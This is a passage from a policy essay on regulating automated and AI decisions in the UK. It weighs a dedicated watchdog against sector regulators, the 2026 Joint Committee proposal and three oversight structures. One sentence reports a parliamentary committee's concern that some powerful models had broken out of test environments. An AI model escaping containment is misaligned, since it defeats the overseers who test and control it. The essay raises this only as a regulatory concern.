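The drawback is that those specialists might not know the sector. Stephenson described how the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), tried to find parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it identified, the parents had not left permanently. Some had come back across the land border from Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. An auditor would have needed to know how people travel to spot that problem in advance, and knowledge of machine learning would have helped very little. A central team could lend its staff to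 sector regulators, but it would need little legal power of its own to do that.

### The case against

Approval can move blame from the operator to the approver. If a regulator clears a benefits system that later cuts off thousands of families, the agency can say it relied on the experts. American medical law shows both this danger and how legislators can limit it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court stopped a man from suing under state law over a heart catheter that had burst, because the federal regulator had approved the device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company, even though the same regulator had approved the drug's label. Congress had barred such claims for devices but not for drugs. An AI law could state that approval is no defence, although a minister could still blame the regulator publicly.

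Compliance can also become symbolic. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment without looking hard at whether they worked. An AI regulator that mostly read impact assessments could make the same mistake, so it would do better to test systems and look for violations itself. Relying on an existing regulator doesn't avoid the problem. New York's consumer department, a general regulator, missed most of the suspected violations of the hiring law.

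Companies might capture a dedicated body, since it would deal with the same few large developers every week and perhaps recruit from them, or a government might underfund it. The EHRC's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small rise expected in the coming financial year. Stephenson called this a 35% cut, which means the money now buys what about £11 million would have bought before. Ofcom and the ICO are less exposed because they charge fees to the organisations they regulate. A levy on large AI developers could protect a new regulator in the same way. Legal independence alone would not, since the EHRC's budget lost value even though it is a statutory body.

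Hospitals, banks and broadcasters already have regulators with expertise in their fields, and a dedicated body might give them contradictory instructions. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. The objection is weaker where no such regulator exists. Stephenson thought healthcare was well regulated but social security much less so, and a new body could concentrate on areas like that.

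Delay also harms people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the number of defendants in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates. If software is that much better than current practice, every month that review delays its use keeps some people in jail unnecessarily.

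How long a review is worth waiting for depends on how much harm it prevents. In an invented example, nine in ten new systems would each prevent 100 wrong decisions a month, while the tenth has a hidden fault that would cause 5,000 wrong decisions before anyone noticed. Reviewers find 80% of these faults, so review prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 400 wrong decisions per system. Each month of waiting allows 100 wrong decisions that a working system would have prevented, or an average of 90 across all systems.

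| Length of review | Errors that review prevents | Errors that waiting causes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 400 | 270 | 130 fewer errors |
| 6 months | 400 | 540 | 140 more errors |

The break-even point is just under four and a half months. An agency can use the wait to run the software on real cases while officials continue to decide without seeing its output, so reviewers have actual results to examine. For minor decisions that people can easily get corrected, a regulator could let the system start immediately and review it later.

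### The comparison with human officials

A critic of dedicated oversight can argue that it holds machines to a standard nobody has applied to officials. No regulator examines a caseworker's reasoning before she starts work, though she may be less accurate and more biased than a computer. Johnson notes that people often defend algorithms on these grounds.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that, with the right rules, algorithms can be easier to audit for discrimination than people are. A manager who rejects a woman because of her sex can give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't rerun the manager's decision with a man's name on the application, but she can do that with software. She can also examine its builders' choices, such as the outcome they told it to predict, the information they let it use and the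 past cases they trained it on.

An employer might train hiring software to predict which applicants will later get good ratings from their managers. If the managers underrate women, the software will learn to do the same. An investigator can find the cause by checking what the designers trained the software to predict. The same prejudice would be much harder to find among 200 managers who each hire two people a year.

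Software is easier to check than human decision-makers only if companies keep the data and somebody has a right to examine it, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues insist on rules about access and records. Their argument therefore supports oversight. If software is easier to check, holding it to a stricter standard isn't necessarily unfair.

British facial recognition shows the advantages and limits of testing an algorithm. Stephenson cited a Home Office report from November 2025, which found that the algorithm used on the police national database had false positive rates of up to 9.9% for Black women. The police could hardly produce such a figure for every officer who compares photographs by eye. But Stephenson also said that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Testing the algorithm would not reveal that officers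 chose those areas.

One part of the complaint about double standards is sound. Regulators should compare software with what it would replace. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims and new software would wrongly refuse 5%. If a regulator rejected the software because 5% was too high, 30 more of every 1,000 people with valid claims would go without money they were due. The regulator would still have to check who the 5% were, and whether they could get the mistake corrected as easily as before.

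### The Joint Committee's proposal

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan and the regulators, sided with the researchers who had wanted a watchdog in 2017. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee, drawn from both Houses, found the law patchy and confused, with no single body to coordinate regulation. It also thought that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

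In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and for Parliament to establish a single, independent regulator by statute. The regulator would receive people's concerns about AI, monitor harms, issue codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that the regulator could pull systems off the market.

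The bill would ban some uses and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Software for shopping or planning social events would face lighter rules. Developers and users of high-risk systems would also have to take reasonable care to prevent harm, in proportion to their role. This partly answers the worry about shifting blame, because an agency would still have this duty after its system was approved.

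The proposal's main weakness is that it covers AI rather than automated decisions. The committee divides AI into machine learning for particular tasks and generative systems such as chatbots. A bill that followed this definition would leave out Universal Credit's monthly calculation and invite disputes about whether it covered simpler statistical programs. A member asked Narayan about a benefit fraud algorithm that had produced discriminatory results. He couldn't remember whether it was an AI model or "just a linear regression model", an older statistical method, but the people it flagged would have been affected the same way in either case.

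The government had until 14 November to reply. It had published nothing by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the letter, ten campaigners and researchers asked the prime minister for an independent regulator with enough power and money to do its job.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a system's deployment. The committee stressed that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. But its main concern was the most powerful models, some of which had broken out of test environments. If the government designed a regulator mainly for those models, its staff might have little time for a council's housing software.

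### Three structures compared

The government could create a new regulator, set up a unit to coordinate the existing ones, or give existing bodies more power. The Open Rights Group has proposed a strong new regulator, accountable to Parliament, that could require audits and block deployments, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central statutory body that would convene the sector regulators and find and fill the gaps between them, which is more than most coordinating units do.

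| Structure | Who has to answer? | Who asks the questions? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Developers, and the agencies and companies that use AI | One specialist body, which answers to Parliament | Penalties, refusal of approval, removal from the market |
| Coordinating unit | Mainly the other regulators | The unit, which answers to ministers or Parliament | Advice and published criticism, unless the unit can act where nobody else does |
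| Extra powers for existing bodies | Agencies and companies within each body's remit | Regulators, auditors and ombudsmen | Fines and orders, depending on the powers that Parliament adds |

HMRC's child benefit checks show how these differences might matter. A new AI regulator could question HMRC's officials and order them to stop the checks, but only if the checks counted as AI. They might not, because comparing travel records with benefit claims needs no machine learning. A coordinating unit could point out that nobody was supervising the checks and ask the ICO to investigate, but parents would go on losing money in the meantime. An ombudsman or auditor with extra powers could suspend the checks whatever software HMRC used. But each existing body might assume another was dealing with the problem, so the law would have to give one of them a clear duty to act.

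For government decisions, giving existing bodies extra powers therefore seems better, provided they also get the staff to use them. A new regulator makes more sense for developers. A company that sells the same model to hospitals, employers and the police may answer to several regulators about how its customers use the model but to none about how it was designed. Thirteen regulators asking separately about the same model would also waste a lot of time.

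A government could combine the structures by letting sector regulators lead and giving a central body the power to step in where none of them acts. This would remove most of the objections about overlap. The central body would need its own rights to information and its own power to impose sanctions, because without them it could only ask another regulator to act.

Somebody also has to question the regulator. In Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate* (2024), a peer recalled a proposal for a permanent committee of both Houses to scrutinise digital regulators, review their codes of practice and publish evidence from whistleblowers. Its members could build expertise that a committee covering all of human rights has little time to acquire. They could still struggle to get answers from ministers, since the two-month deadline that the government missed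 in November is a convention with no fixed penalty for ignoring it.
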